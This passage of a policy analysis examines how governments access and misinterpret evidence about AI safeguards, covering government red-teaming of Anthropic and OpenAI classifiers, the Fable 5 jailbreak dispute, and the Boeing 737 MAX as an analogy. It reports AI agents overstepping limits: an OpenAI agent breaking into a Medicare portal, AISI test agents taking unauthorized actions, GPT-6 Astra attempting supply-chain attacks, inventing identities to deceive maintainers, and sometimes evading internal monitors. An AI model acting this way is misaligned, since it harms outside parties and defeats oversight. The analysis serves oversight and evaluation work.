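The government and Anthropic may have needed to combine these two kinds of knowledge in June. Officials reportedly suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, and Anthropic says the White House never raised the subject. If the suspicion was real, neither could settle the question alone, because the government had a suspect and Anthropic had the logs that might have shown what the suspect did.

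Both sides have reasons to withhold information. *Position* (2025), a paper on outside evaluation of commercial models, points out that training a leading model costs tens of millions of dollars, so its owner guards the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, even from some of its own staff. Evaluators have reason to keep their test questions private, because a developer that sees them can train the model to handle them. An intelligence agency that explains how it knows about an attacker may lose its source.

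### What government testers got in 2025

The best-documented case of officials seeing inside a developer's safeguards is CAISI and AISI's work with Anthropic in the year to September 2025. Anthropic gave both bodies several early versions of the classifiers for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, so they could report weaknesses while the company could still change the design. It also gave them versions of the model ranging from unprotected to fully safeguarded. Testers could develop an attack on the unprotected model and then adapt it to versions with more safeguards.

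The unprotected model also helped with grading. When testers got a forbidden answer past a classifier, they could compare it with the unprotected model's answer to see whether it was as good or too vague to help anyone. Anthropic gave the testers its list of prohibited requests, its grading criteria and the weaknesses it already knew about, which helped them focus their search. At the busiest times, the teams were in touch every day.

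OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar access. From May 2025, AISI tested prototypes of OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse and could read the reasoning that the company's monitoring models wrote before judging a conversation. OpenAI also turned off account bans for the testers. They sent the company more than a dozen detailed reports, and toward the end they could still find universal jailbreaks, but only after triggering the moderation system many times. OpenAI concluded that a real attacker would probably be banned before finishing.

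Testers need time as well as access. CAISI, the American testing body, found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks for users, and at first judged them useless to an attacker because of the product's other protections. On further analysis, the team found a way to bypass those protections about half the time. If CAISI had stopped at its first judgment, its report would have wrongly reassured officials. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

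Both institutes have confirmed the outline. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* says the companies gave the institute non-public tools and details of their safeguards. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) is a short notice that refers readers to the companies' posts for the findings. The public therefore knows what government testers found mainly because the companies chose to describe it.

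The companies could also end the access whenever they liked. In October 2025 a British minister told Parliament that AISI tests models "in voluntary collaboration" with developers (Narayan, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*). AISI had tested more than 30 models by then.

### The model that British testers did not get

On June 16, 2026, a British government spokesman told the House of Lords that AISI was one of a handful of organizations with access to both Mythos and Fable before their release, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Less than three months later, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without letting AISI test it first. The Financial Times broke the story, and TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* adds that comparable American organizations got access and that Anthropic gave no explanation.

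AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, later supported part of the report. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, he wrote that Anthropic had made clear at release that no organization outside the United States had Mythos 5.1. So Anthropic had not singled out AISI, but British officials who wanted to know how the model behaved still did not have it.

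One possible explanation is pressure from Washington. ITPro cites a Politico report that the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to give AISI their next models, released on September 22, until American authorities had tested them. A senior US official called this the policy for "every new frontier model". AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release only weeks earlier, so if the official was right, the policy must sometimes leave AISI time to test a model between the American tests and its release.

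Another possibility is caution after an accident. Ticong (2026) notes in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that AISI had recently recorded 19 unauthorized actions by AI agents in its cyber tests, 17 of them involving Mythos 5. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' cyber safeguards. Anthropic then paused some outside cyber evaluations and tightened its controls. Such caution could explain a general pause, but not why American organizations got the model and British ones didn't.

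Anthropic may also have expected AISI to find something embarrassing, although nothing in the reporting suggests this. British officials could not tell from the refusal alone which of these explanations was correct.

AISI could still test the model if it got access after release, or it could test Fable 5.1, which has the same underlying model with stronger safeguards. But as Ticong points out, by then it is too late for the developer to change the safeguards before launch.

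### The Medicare files

Australian officials did not even know there was anything to ask about. Early on June 19, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance system, and retrieved non-public data. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI said its review found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information.

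Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages that the government gave to Parliament:

| Date (Australian time) | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | Up to 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
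| September 11 | Agency staff notice the email in a daily check | 84 |
| September 19 | The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute have been told | 92 |

The delay had three causes. For up to 54 days, OpenAI apparently didn't notice what its agent had done, and it found out only while reviewing billions of past evaluation and training runs. It then knew for at least 29 days before telling the Australians. The warning took another nine days to get from a public tip-off inbox to the people who coordinate national policy, a delay that was partly the government's fault.

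The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal the breach (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’ for OpenAI*, 2026). At a parliamentary hearing on October 6, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologized and said the company had learned "that it is better to inform, even with partial information" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, 2026). He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, 2026).

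The breach shows how much officials depend on a developer's logs, even for an attack on their own computers. Because it happened during internal testing, it provides little evidence of how well OpenAI's safeguards stop customers from misusing a released model.

### The state of the American testing center

In principle, the US government can see more than any other government, because the leading developers are American and several have agreed to let CAISI test their models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that CAISI had added Google, Microsoft and xAI to its existing partners, Anthropic and OpenAI. The Commerce Department soon removed the announcement from its website.

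By November the center, now called CAISSI, was struggling. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. It had no permanent head. In April the administration had hired a director and fired him within days, his replacement had resigned after a few months, and the head of the center's parent institute was filling in. The center had also stopped publishing its research.

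Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, written in July, gives a slightly better picture of the money. It puts CAISI's funding at about $15 million for the year, counting half of a two-year, $10 million loan. AISI receives almost six times as much and employs more than three times the staff. The two estimates are close, since both imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million.

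The center also competes for staff with companies that pay far more. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House committee that the center needed more resources to attract skilled people for temporary stints in government, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The committee's bill would give the center $20 million a year, but the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thought it would eventually need closer to $100 million.

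The center stopped publishing because officials told it to, not because it lacked money. In June, officials including Sean Cairncross told it to halt its public model assessments while the administration carried out the president's new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The center kept testing models internally, so the halt probably explains why nobody outside has seen its assessment of Fable 5.

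Transformer also reports that CAISI seems to have tested the model days before the shutdown, with little effect on the decision. If so, the government had some test results of its own on June 12. But Amazon's report reached officials only the night before, so tests from earlier in the week would not have covered the technique it described unless CAISI had heard about that technique elsewhere or found it independently. Officials could have learned from the results how capable the model was, and perhaps how its safeguards performed in general, without being able to settle the question Amodei and Bessent were arguing about.

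There was therefore a second information gap, inside the government, between the people who understood the tests and the decision-makers several levels above them. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House, because problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had convinced officials there that the center's leaders should be closer to decisions. A month later, the Associated Press reported that staff had been told to report informally to a White House office. Supporters think this could give the testers more influence. Critics fear that political officials could change or suppress inconvenient findings. Outsiders would have trouble noticing such interference as long as the center publishes nothing.

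### When silence counts as bad news

Officials who see only the evidence a developer chooses to show them can still learn something from that choice. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each worked out the logic in 1981. In *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, Milgrom (2008) gives the example of a furnace salesman who shows a customer a chart on which one model has the lowest lifetime cost. A sensible customer wonders what is on the charts the salesman didn't show.

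Suppose each developer has measured how long skilled attackers need to break its safeguards, and the result is equally likely to be 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 hours (invented figures). A developer can publish its result or stay silent, but it can't lie. If every developer stayed silent, officials would assume the average, 30 hours, so developers with 40 or 50 hours would gain by publishing. Once they publish, officials know that a silent developer's result is 10, 20 or 30 hours, and they lower their estimate to 20. The developer with 30 hours then gains by publishing, which lowers the estimate to 15, so the developer with 20 hours publishes too. Only a developer with the worst result has nothing to gain by publishing, so officials can assume that a silent developer's result is 10 hours.

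Economists call this chain of disclosures "unraveling". If it worked for AI safeguards, officials would hardly need powers to demand documents, because they could assume the worst about whatever a developer left out.

The argument fails when officials don't know whether the evidence exists. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the developer never ran the test, in which case it has to stay silent and its safeguards are average, at 30 hours. A developer with a bad result can now pass for one that never ran the test. Those with 10 or 20 hours stay silent, the others publish, and the officials' best estimate for a silent developer is

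(0.5 × 30 + 0.1 × 10 + 0.1 × 20) / 0.7 ≈ 26 hours.

Officials give the developer with the worst safeguards credit for more than two and a half times its true result, and they rate the honest developer that never ran the test a little too low.

The Medicare breach fits this second case. Until September, nobody in Canberra had reason to think OpenAI was withholding anything, so its silence looked the same as that of a company whose agents hadn't broken into anything. The same was true of an earlier incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki site. Nolan (2026) wrote in Fortune that OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it, although some employees said they had known for weeks. Anthropic caused a similar problem on a smaller scale when it launched Fable 5 with a safeguard that was not visible to users, since an evaluator who doesn't know a block exists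 can't ask for a record of it.

Silence is also hard to interpret when there are other reasons for it. Unraveling requires that disclosure have no downside for the developer. AISI's exclusion from Mythos 5.1 would be a bad sign about the model if Anthropic had been free to share it and chose not to. But if the White House had requested the exclusion, AISI would have been shut out whether the model was good or bad. For the same reason, outsiders can't conclude anything from the lack of a CAISI report on a particular model. A missing report might be suspicious if the center published most of its assessments, but it now publishes none, favorable or not.

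The argument regains some force if officials know which tests exist. If a developer had to register each safeguard test before running it, officials would know when a result was missing, even if they never saw the other results. A duty to report incidents would also help, because a company with nothing to report would have to say so, and a false statement is easier to punish than silence. OpenAI has said that the industry has no clear standard for reporting when its models misbehave, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, and Kwon told the Australian inquiry that the company would support mandatory reporting of breaches.

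### How the choice of test can win approval

Even a developer that reports every result honestly can influence officials by choosing what to test. Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* shows this in the analogous case of a prosecutor who designs an investigation and must report the outcome truthfully to a judge.

Suppose officials think there is a 30% chance that a model's safeguards are adequate, and will approve its release if that chance is at least 50%. Now suppose they review 100 such models, 30 of which have adequate safeguards. They would reject all 100 without a test, but a perfect test would let them approve the 30 with adequate safeguards.

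The developer can do better with a weaker test. It designs one that every adequate system passes, and that an inadequate system passes three times in seven. Then

70 × 3/7 = 30

inadequate systems pass along with the 30 adequate ones. Of the 60 that pass, half are adequate, so a pass raises the officials' belief to

30 / (30 + 30) = 50%,

and they approve. The developer wins approval 60% of the time, twice as often as with a perfect test, without deceiving anyone. It can't do better than that, because at least half of the approved systems have to be adequate and there are only 30 of those.

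This test does not help the officials make more correct decisions. Without it, they would reject all 100 models and be right about 70. With it, they correctly approve the 30 adequate models and reject 40 of the 70 inadequate ones, so they are still right about 70.

A developer could create such a test just by choosing when to stop. Suppose red-teamers find a universal jailbreak on average once every 100 hours in an inadequate system, and never in an adequate one. An inadequate system would pass an 85-hour test about 43% of the time, or three times in seven. It would pass a 300-hour test only 5% of the time, so a pass would raise the officials' belief that the system is adequate to about 90%. A system card would list a pass on either test as a clean result.

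Officials can protect themselves by requiring more certainty. The developer's highest possible approval rate is the starting chance that its system is adequate divided by the certainty officials require, here 30% / 50% = 60%. If officials required 90% certainty, that rate would fall to about 33%, and the developer would have to choose a test that catches about 95% of inadequate systems.

### Where the persuasion model breaks down

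In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, officials know exactly how often an inadequate system would pass. No one knows this for AI safeguards, because no one has a set of systems known to be adequate or inadequate on which to try the test. If officials believe that only 5% of inadequate systems would pass when the true figure is 43%, they will be 90% confident that a system that passes is adequate when they should be only 50% confident. Officials who are too skeptical make the opposite mistake and reject adequate systems.

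The prosecutor also has to report whatever the investigation finds, while a developer can drop a test that goes badly and run another. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* studies what happens when someone may have influenced a supposedly honest report and the audience can't tell. In the example above, 40 systems fail the test. If the developer gets a fifth of those failures reported as passes, 68 systems appear to pass but only 30 of them are adequate, so a system that appears to pass has a 44% chance of being adequate. Officials who understand this approve nothing. The developer could regain their approval with a stricter test, but if more than three in seven failures might be reported as passes, even a perfect test would not persuade them. A developer with good safeguards therefore benefits when someone else reports its results.

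The two sides may also start with different beliefs, a case Alonso and Câmara examine in *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*. Suppose the developer is 90% sure that its safeguards are adequate and officials are only 10% sure. To persuade them, the developer needs a test that an inadequate system passes no more than one time in nine. By its own estimate, it would win approval 91% of the time with that test and 90% with a perfect one. A developer that is this confident loses almost no chance of approval by letting outsiders design a rigorous test. If it resists, officials should ask why, though it may be worried about leaks or delays.

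Kamenica and Gentzkow also assume that the sender knows no more than the receiver when it picks the test. But a developer's own staff have usually attacked the safeguards before it hires outside red-teamers, so it has some idea of which tests the safeguards would fail. An official should therefore ask which tests the developer considered and rejected.

Finally, officials in the model see only the evidence from the developer's test. AISI, however, chose its own attacks on Fable 5 and got less favorable results than the bounty did. A developer gains much less from designing an easy test when a government can run its own, but the government needs access to the AI model and people skilled enough to attack it.

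## How evidence about safeguards comes to be misread

Officials with good access and honest test results can still draw the wrong conclusion. Critics accused the administration of doing so in June, when it treated Amazon's finding as a reason to withdraw Fable 5. Officials can also take evidence to show that a safeguard is better than it is, as American regulators did with the Boeing 737 MAX.

### Taking a narrow jailbreak for a general failure

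People use the word "jailbreak" for both narrow and universal jailbreaks. An official who watches a demonstration sees the safeguards fail once but sees none of the requests they blocked, and can easily conclude that the safeguards don't work.

Amodei argued against that conclusion on June 12 in three calls with about half a dozen senior officials, according to a Politico account quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Once And Future Fable #2*. Mowshowitz concludes that the officials either didn't understand him or didn't believe him. Only the first would be a misreading, because an official could understand the distinction and still doubt that Anthropic knew, within a day, how far the technique reached.

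The public evidence suggests this error but doesn't establish it. David Sacks wrote as if the bypass had opened up all of Mythos's cyber abilities, but he was passing on what others had told him. Testing the technique on attack tasks that weaker models fail, as proposed earlier, would catch the error. A technique that works only on code review is narrow, even if the demonstration looked alarming.

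### How much a jailbreak report should change an official's mind

Suppose officials think there is a 10% chance (all figures here are invented) that a new model's safeguards have a serious flaw, one that gives attackers dangerous help they can't get elsewhere. If the flaw exists, there is a 95% chance that someone reports a jailbreak in the first week. If it doesn't, the chance is still 80%, because every model can be jailbroken somehow and many people are trying.

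Then a report arrives. By Bayes' theorem, the chance of a serious flaw is now

(0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.80) ≈ 12%.

In 1,000 launches like this one, 100 models would have a serious flaw, and 95 of those would produce a report. Of the 900 without one, 720 would also produce a report. Officials would therefore receive 815 reports, of which only 95 would concern a serious flaw.

Now suppose testers repeat the reported technique on tasks that weaker models fail, and that this test is right 90% of the time, whether or not the flaw is serious. It comes out positive for about 86 of the 95 serious cases and 72 of the 720 others, so a positive result raises the chance of a serious flaw to 54%, and a negative result lowers it to 1.4%.

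A positive test raises officials' estimate of the chance that the flaw is serious much more than the report did, because a serious flaw makes a positive result nine times as likely but a report only about 1.2 times as likely. Even so, nearly half of the positive results would be false alarms, so officials would want a second test before treating the matter as settled.

Extra reports are weaker evidence than they may seem. At least five other companies reportedly called officials after Amazon did. If all six had found jailbreaks independently, the chance of a serious flaw in this example would rise from 12% to about 24%, still well below the chance after one positive replication. If the five were repeating Amazon's news, the chance would stay at 12%.

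An official who would withdraw a model when the estimate rises to 12% had nearly as good a reason to object at the starting estimate of 10%, before anyone had reported anything. The report prompts the decision, but the official's real reason is the starting estimate.

### Taking results without safeguards for results about the product

Evaluators measure capability with the safeguards off, but the result often circulates under the product's name.

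AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 are a good example. Several incidents that summer, in which AI agents given a hacking exercise attacked real outsiders, had prompted the tests. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 simulated scenarios. In each, the model faces a difficult exercise with a stated list of permitted targets, earlier attempts have failed, and internet access seems to be on by accident. Other AI models simulated the network and the people on it, so nothing real was at risk. The researchers ran each scenario five times, for up to 200 turns each time.

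In 29% of runs, Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an open-source project outside the exercise. This is a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software the target relies on. The older GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 6% of runs. GPT-5.5 never did, but the researchers tested it on fewer scenarios. Astra also invented identities to deceive the project's maintainers.

The researchers had turned off Astra's cyber classifiers. They write that OpenAI's safeguards would probably have stopped many of these attacks, but they did not measure how many. With safeguards on, the published rate of 29% could fall to about 1.5% if they stopped 95% of the attacks, or to about 15% if they stopped half.

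Nobody was trying to trick the model into misbehaving, so the figure is also not a jailbreak rate. It doesn't describe ordinary use either, because the researchers wrote the scenarios to bring out this behavior. On the ten scenarios that had caused the most trouble in early testing, adding one sentence to say that anything not listed was out of scope cut the attacks from 26 in 50 runs to 4 in 49.

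Other limits make the result harder to interpret. Astra often reasoned about whether its surroundings were real and sometimes cited the simulation to justify attacking, so it might behave better with real targets. But some runs ended while the model was still stuck on an early step, such as opening a fake account, so a longer test might have produced more attacks.

Astra's training evidently can't be relied on to keep it within bounds in this situation. The classifiers, the sandbox that isolates the model and the monitoring therefore matter more, and officials have good reason to test them. But the result isn't evidence that any of them fails. The most useful check is to ask for the same test with the safeguards on and compare the two figures. The jailbreak figures in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) need the same check, because OpenAI attacked the model directly, without the classifiers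 it uses in production.

Nothing public establishes that officials made this mistake with Fable 5, and some evidence suggests they did not. Sacks said the guardrails were what separated Fable 5 from Mythos, so he knew the difference. But the day before the order, Senator Warner had relayed the claim that Mythos broke into the NSA's classified systems. Officials who had just heard that may have found it hard to distinguish the two models.

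### Losing the caveats on the way to the top

On December 1, AISI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra had taken over Zero Energy, a simulated company network, in every run they completed. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists AISI's caveats. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and no security staff were watching the network. A Windows feature that protects stored passwords was off. The software updates dated from before September, and a misconfigured router gave the models an easier start than AISI had intended. An official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the test didn't prove AI could reliably break into any well-defended organization.

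Headlines have no room for these details. The five hours in Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* was the time of the fastest run. The typical run took about 15 hours, as the article explains.

The caveats about the September tests disappeared in stages. The full report states at the start that the researchers used simulations and turned the classifiers off. The one-line summary on AISI's own blog keeps "in simulations" but doesn't mention the classifiers. The headline of Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) omits both caveats, though the article includes them. "Told not to" best fits the runs with the added sentence about scope, where attacks were rare, but a hurried reader could easily connect it to the 29%.

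The writers in that chain dropped caveats without being dishonest. Each had less room than the last, and a caveat is the easiest thing to cut because the sentence still makes sense without it. If a finding has six caveats and passes through three people who each keep 70% of the caveats they receive (invented figures), about two reach the minister, who can't tell that any are missing.

Amazon's finding went from researchers to a chief executive to the Treasury Secretary within days. The public descriptions of it vary a great deal:

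| Who described it | What Amazon's researchers did, in that description |
|---|---|
| Katie Moussouris, who had read the paper (Luta Security) | Asked the model to fix code, then turned its output into test scripts in several manual steps |
| Anthropic on June 12 | Identified a small number of known, minor vulnerabilities |
| Unnamed sources, in Axios | Got into parts of Mythos that pose a national security threat |
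| David Sacks, in Tom's Hardware | Broke the guardrails between the consumer model and Mythos's unrestricted cyber abilities |

Each side's summary leaves out the details that were awkward for it. The two alarming versions omit the manual work and the ordinary wording of the request, while Anthropic's omits the code that demonstrated an exploit, which the company acknowledged on June 30.

Jassy had added a caveat, stressing that all frontier models worried him. If it reached the officials who made the decision, it had little effect, since one of them told Axios that other models were not a national security threat. They may have considered his point and rejected it. No public record shows what he told Bessent or what Bessent told the others, so the case that this error occurred rests on how much the descriptions changed.

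An official can check their understanding of a finding by writing a one-paragraph summary and having the researchers correct it before anyone acts. On June 12, that would have taken perhaps an hour.

### Misjudging a source with expertise and a commercial interest

Officials could make a mistake by trusting Amazon on everything because of its expertise, or by dismissing it because it both invested in Anthropic and competed with it.

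It helps to separate what a source observed from what it concluded. Amazon observed that a certain request got Fable 5 to find flaws. Anyone with access could repeat this in an afternoon, so Amazon's motives hardly matter. Whether the result was dangerous is a judgment, which depends on Amazon's expertise and may reflect its interests. Politico reported that officials felt Amazon had given them "proof", which suggests that they trusted the judgment because they trusted the observation, though this inference rests on one word from one account.

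Officials also had to consider how selective Amazon was about what it reported. In the example above, people report a jailbreak 80% of the time even when nothing serious is wrong. If Amazon would have taken a harmless finding to the White House only 20% of the time, its report would raise the chance of a serious flaw from 10% to about 35%.

The answer depends partly on who started the conversation. An investor that volunteers bad news about its own investment probably thinks the news is important, but if officials asked the company for feedback, it would pass on whatever it had. The accounts conflict on this. Amazon's only public comment, quoted in Fortune (2026), was that governments often seek its counsel on security risks. That fits slightly better with the account in which officials asked for feedback, but it doesn't confirm it.

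The same reasoning applies to Anthropic, which knew its safeguards better than anyone and had a product to protect. Officials seem to have discounted its judgment heavily. That would have been right if they had also asked a third party to repeat the work, but no public account mentions them doing so before the order.

### Letting old disputes decide whom to believe

By June the administration and Anthropic had fought over military contracts and the list of Mythos partners. Semafor's *Anthropic comes to Washington to meet White House officials* (2026) described the order as coming against "a backdrop of enmity".

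After the quarrel over the partner list, officials had reason to wonder whether Anthropic would tell them promptly about a problem. But they could learn nothing about how well a classifier works from the quarrel over autonomous weapons.

Distrust also reinforces itself. An official who distrusts a company discounts its claim that a jailbreak is minor, then treats the claim as new evidence that the company isn't serious. But a company would say the same thing if the jailbreak really were minor, and an official who trusted the company would take it as calm expertise.

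Officials told Politico that when they first tried to reach Amodei on June 12, they heard he was at a wellness retreat. Anthropic called this "absolutely false". A person close to the company said he was on the phone within 75 minutes, and that Anthropic had offered other senior leaders in the meantime. Mowshowitz points out that a Pentagon official had made much the same complaint about Amodei in the earlier dispute. Whoever is right, the delay has no bearing on what the jailbreak could do, but it may have looked like confirmation to people who already thought the company arrogant.

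The enmity is well documented. The record suggests that it influenced the order but can't prove it, and Sacks wrote that anyone who connected the two was wrong. The enmity could also mislead Anthropic's supporters if they assume that a hostile administration must have been mistaken. Mowshowitz thought the order was foolish, but he allowed that the threat might have been real and warned against assuming that the company will be right next time.

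Officials can protect themselves by giving reviewers the technical report with the developer's name removed. The reviewers might guess the name, but they would still have to give reasons that don't depend on it. Officials can also run the same request on a rival's model and ask whether the result would justify withdrawing that model.

### Reading a warning about the model as an admission about its safeguards

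Stan writes in *Anthropic's AI safety paradox* (2026) that no company's warnings have been "turned against it quite so brutally". In January, Amodei published a 19,000-word essay on the dangers of AI. Anthropic then withheld Mythos Preview and called for the industry to slow down. After that, the statement that Fable 5 was safe to release could sound like a contradiction.

Fortune reported the warnings and the reassurance together at launch. They concerned different things, so they did not contradict each other. In the earlier formula for added risk, *p* × (*U* − *B*), the warnings are about *U*, the harm to expect with an unprotected model. They give no information about *p*, the chance of getting past the safeguards.

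OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra makes the same separation. It rates the model's cyber capability as Critical, the top level of the company's scale, and separately claims that the model resists jailbreaks better than its predecessor. An official could accept either claim and reject the other.

Among the errors that make safeguards look too weak, this one is clearest in the public record, at least in Sacks's argument. He inferred from Anthropic's description of Mythos as a cyberweapon that any bypass of Fable 5 had to be serious. He was partly right, because a high *U* makes every bypass worth investigating, but he could not learn from any description of Mythos what this bypass had unlocked.

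Officials can check their reading of the evidence by labelling each of a developer's statements as being about the model, the safeguards or the remaining risk, and using it only to answer that question. This is in their own interest, because if they treat warnings as admissions of fault, the next developer may withhold its worst capability results.

### When regulators were too reassured: the Boeing 737 MAX

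Two new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading triggered flight-control software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft in 2017. Several official investigations examined how the agency came to approve a system it did not fully understand.

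Boeing originally designed MCAS for rare high-speed maneuvers. The software could move the stabilizer, the horizontal surface at the tail, by at most 0.6 degrees at a time, and it acted only when the nose angle was steep and the g-forces were strong. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and dropped the g-force condition, so that a single bad sensor could trigger it.

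The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had presented MCAS to the FAA as a modification of an existing system and had not submitted certification documents detailing the 2016 change. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the staff who approved the level of pilot training told the inspector general that they did not. The people who needed the information were therefore working from an outdated description of the system.

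The Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, found that the certification documents contained no evaluation of MCAS as a complete system. Separate groups at the FAA had received fragments of information about it, and no group had enough to understand the whole system.

The tests were reassuring partly because they left out the conditions of a real failure. Boeing had used a simulator to check how pilots would respond if MCAS moved the stabilizer by mistake. According to the National Transportation Safety Board (2019), those tests did not reproduce the faulty sensor reading that would cause the mistake. In a real aircraft, that reading also sets off other alarms, so the pilots in the two crashes faced a far more confusing situation than the pilots in the simulator.

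The FAA also never received one bad test result. The House transportation committee's final report (2020) describes a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS and called the outcome catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed a response within four seconds. The committee also found cases in which FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's urging, so a regulator's friendly relationship with a company can distort its judgment as badly as a hostile one.

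In December 2018, after the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency had already reminded pilots of the procedure for this kind of fault. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash happened in March 2019.

An AI developer could mislead officials in the same ways, with or without meaning to. It might retrain a classifier or widen what the model can do after the main tests, and officials would then base their approval on tests of an earlier version. Testing safeguards with undisguised requests is like testing MCAS without the other alarms, because real attackers disguise their requests. Officials can guard against this by asking for a list of everything that changed since each test, and by making one person responsible for understanding all the safeguards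 together. They should also ask for a signed statement of the worst result anyone in the company has seen.

The comparison has limits. Unlike a faulty sensor, attackers look for weaknesses, so a safeguard that passes an honest test can still fail a month later. The FAA was also too reassured even though it had legal powers, detailed standards and decades of experience with aircraft, whereas AI testers mostly depend on voluntary access.

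### Reassuring misreadings of AI tests

AISI made a smaller mistake of this kind with its own equipment. When models were weaker, it had accepted the risk of letting agents use the open internet during cyber tests. Its *Incident Report* (2026) concedes that AISI did not revisit this judgment quickly enough as models improved. Internet access made possible the unauthorized actions its test agents took in July. AISI had no monitoring built to watch the evaluation as it ran, and it learned of the actions when its general security monitoring flagged traffic on an anonymity network. The judgment had been sensible but had gone out of date, and nobody had withheld anything. An expiry date, or a rule to review the judgment for each new model, would have caught the problem.

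Two honest sets of tests can give opposite results, as happened with Astra. On September 3, OpenAI reported that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorized scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra was flagged for serious misbehavior about half as many times as Sol. Less than four weeks later, AISI reported that Astra left its authorized scope far more often than Sol.

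Both can be right, because OpenAI's simulation covered its staff's coding work, while AISI gave the model a hacking problem that it had already failed to solve. An official who had read only OpenAI's overview would have been too reassured about the situation that had caused trouble over the summer. OpenAI partly corrected this on September 9 by adding to the system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

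An official might skip the warning in the same overview that Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when the company instructed it to carry out certain sabotage tasks. Anyone relying on monitoring as the last line of defense would need to look up how often that happened.

Officials can also be too reassured if they mistake a protected model's results for the abilities of the underlying model, and so underestimate what a jailbreak might release. Kapoor's objection to the hidden limit also applied to other blocks. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, several independent organizations could not fully evaluate Fable 5, and even professional testers could not readily tell which model had answered. Testing with little computing power has a similar effect, since AISI found that raising the limit changes how capable an agent appears.

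Reassuring evidence can be weak too. Suppose again that there is a 10% chance of a serious flaw, and that a short test comes out clean 95% of the time when there is no flaw and 80% of the time when there is one. A clean result lowers the chance of a flaw only to about 9%. An official who feels much safer after such a test is overreacting to weak evidence, just like one who panics at a single jailbreak report.

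There is little evidence about whether officials were ever too reassured about Fable 5. Anthropic's side says the government knew the launch date and raised no objection, but nobody has described what officials had reviewed by then. It is also unclear whether officials were too reassured when they decided to lift the controls. If they took the 99% figure that Anthropic gave for Amazon's technique as evidence about techniques nobody had tried yet, they mistook a narrow result for a general one and were too reassured by it. However, the US official said that CAISI and the NSA sent Anthropic back for further fixes, which is some evidence that at least the testers were harder to satisfy than that.

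## Who decides on release, and what each mistake costs

In June, officials first decided to force Fable 5 offline and then decided to let it return. If forcing it offline was a mistake, users needlessly lost a useful model for 18 days. If letting it return was a mistake, attackers may still have a way past its safeguards. Who decides matters because the people who make these mistakes mostly don't bear the consequences.

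| Arrangement | Who can stop a release | Reasons and appeal | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer alone | The developer | Whatever it chooses to publish | OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra |
| Voluntary government testing | Still the developer | None required | The testing framework under the June 2 executive order |
| Emergency order | A government department | Few reasons, and a court challenge only afterward | The export controls on Fable 5 |
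| Statutory process | A regulator | Stated grounds and a right of appeal | The European Union's power over general-purpose models |

### Putting a price on each mistake

Suppose a day offline costs the developer and its customers $20 million, and a day's exposure to a serious flaw causes $1 billion in expected harm (invented figures). By the earlier rule (*q* × *L* > *C*), withdrawal pays whenever the chance of such a flaw is above

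$20 million / $1 billion = 2%.

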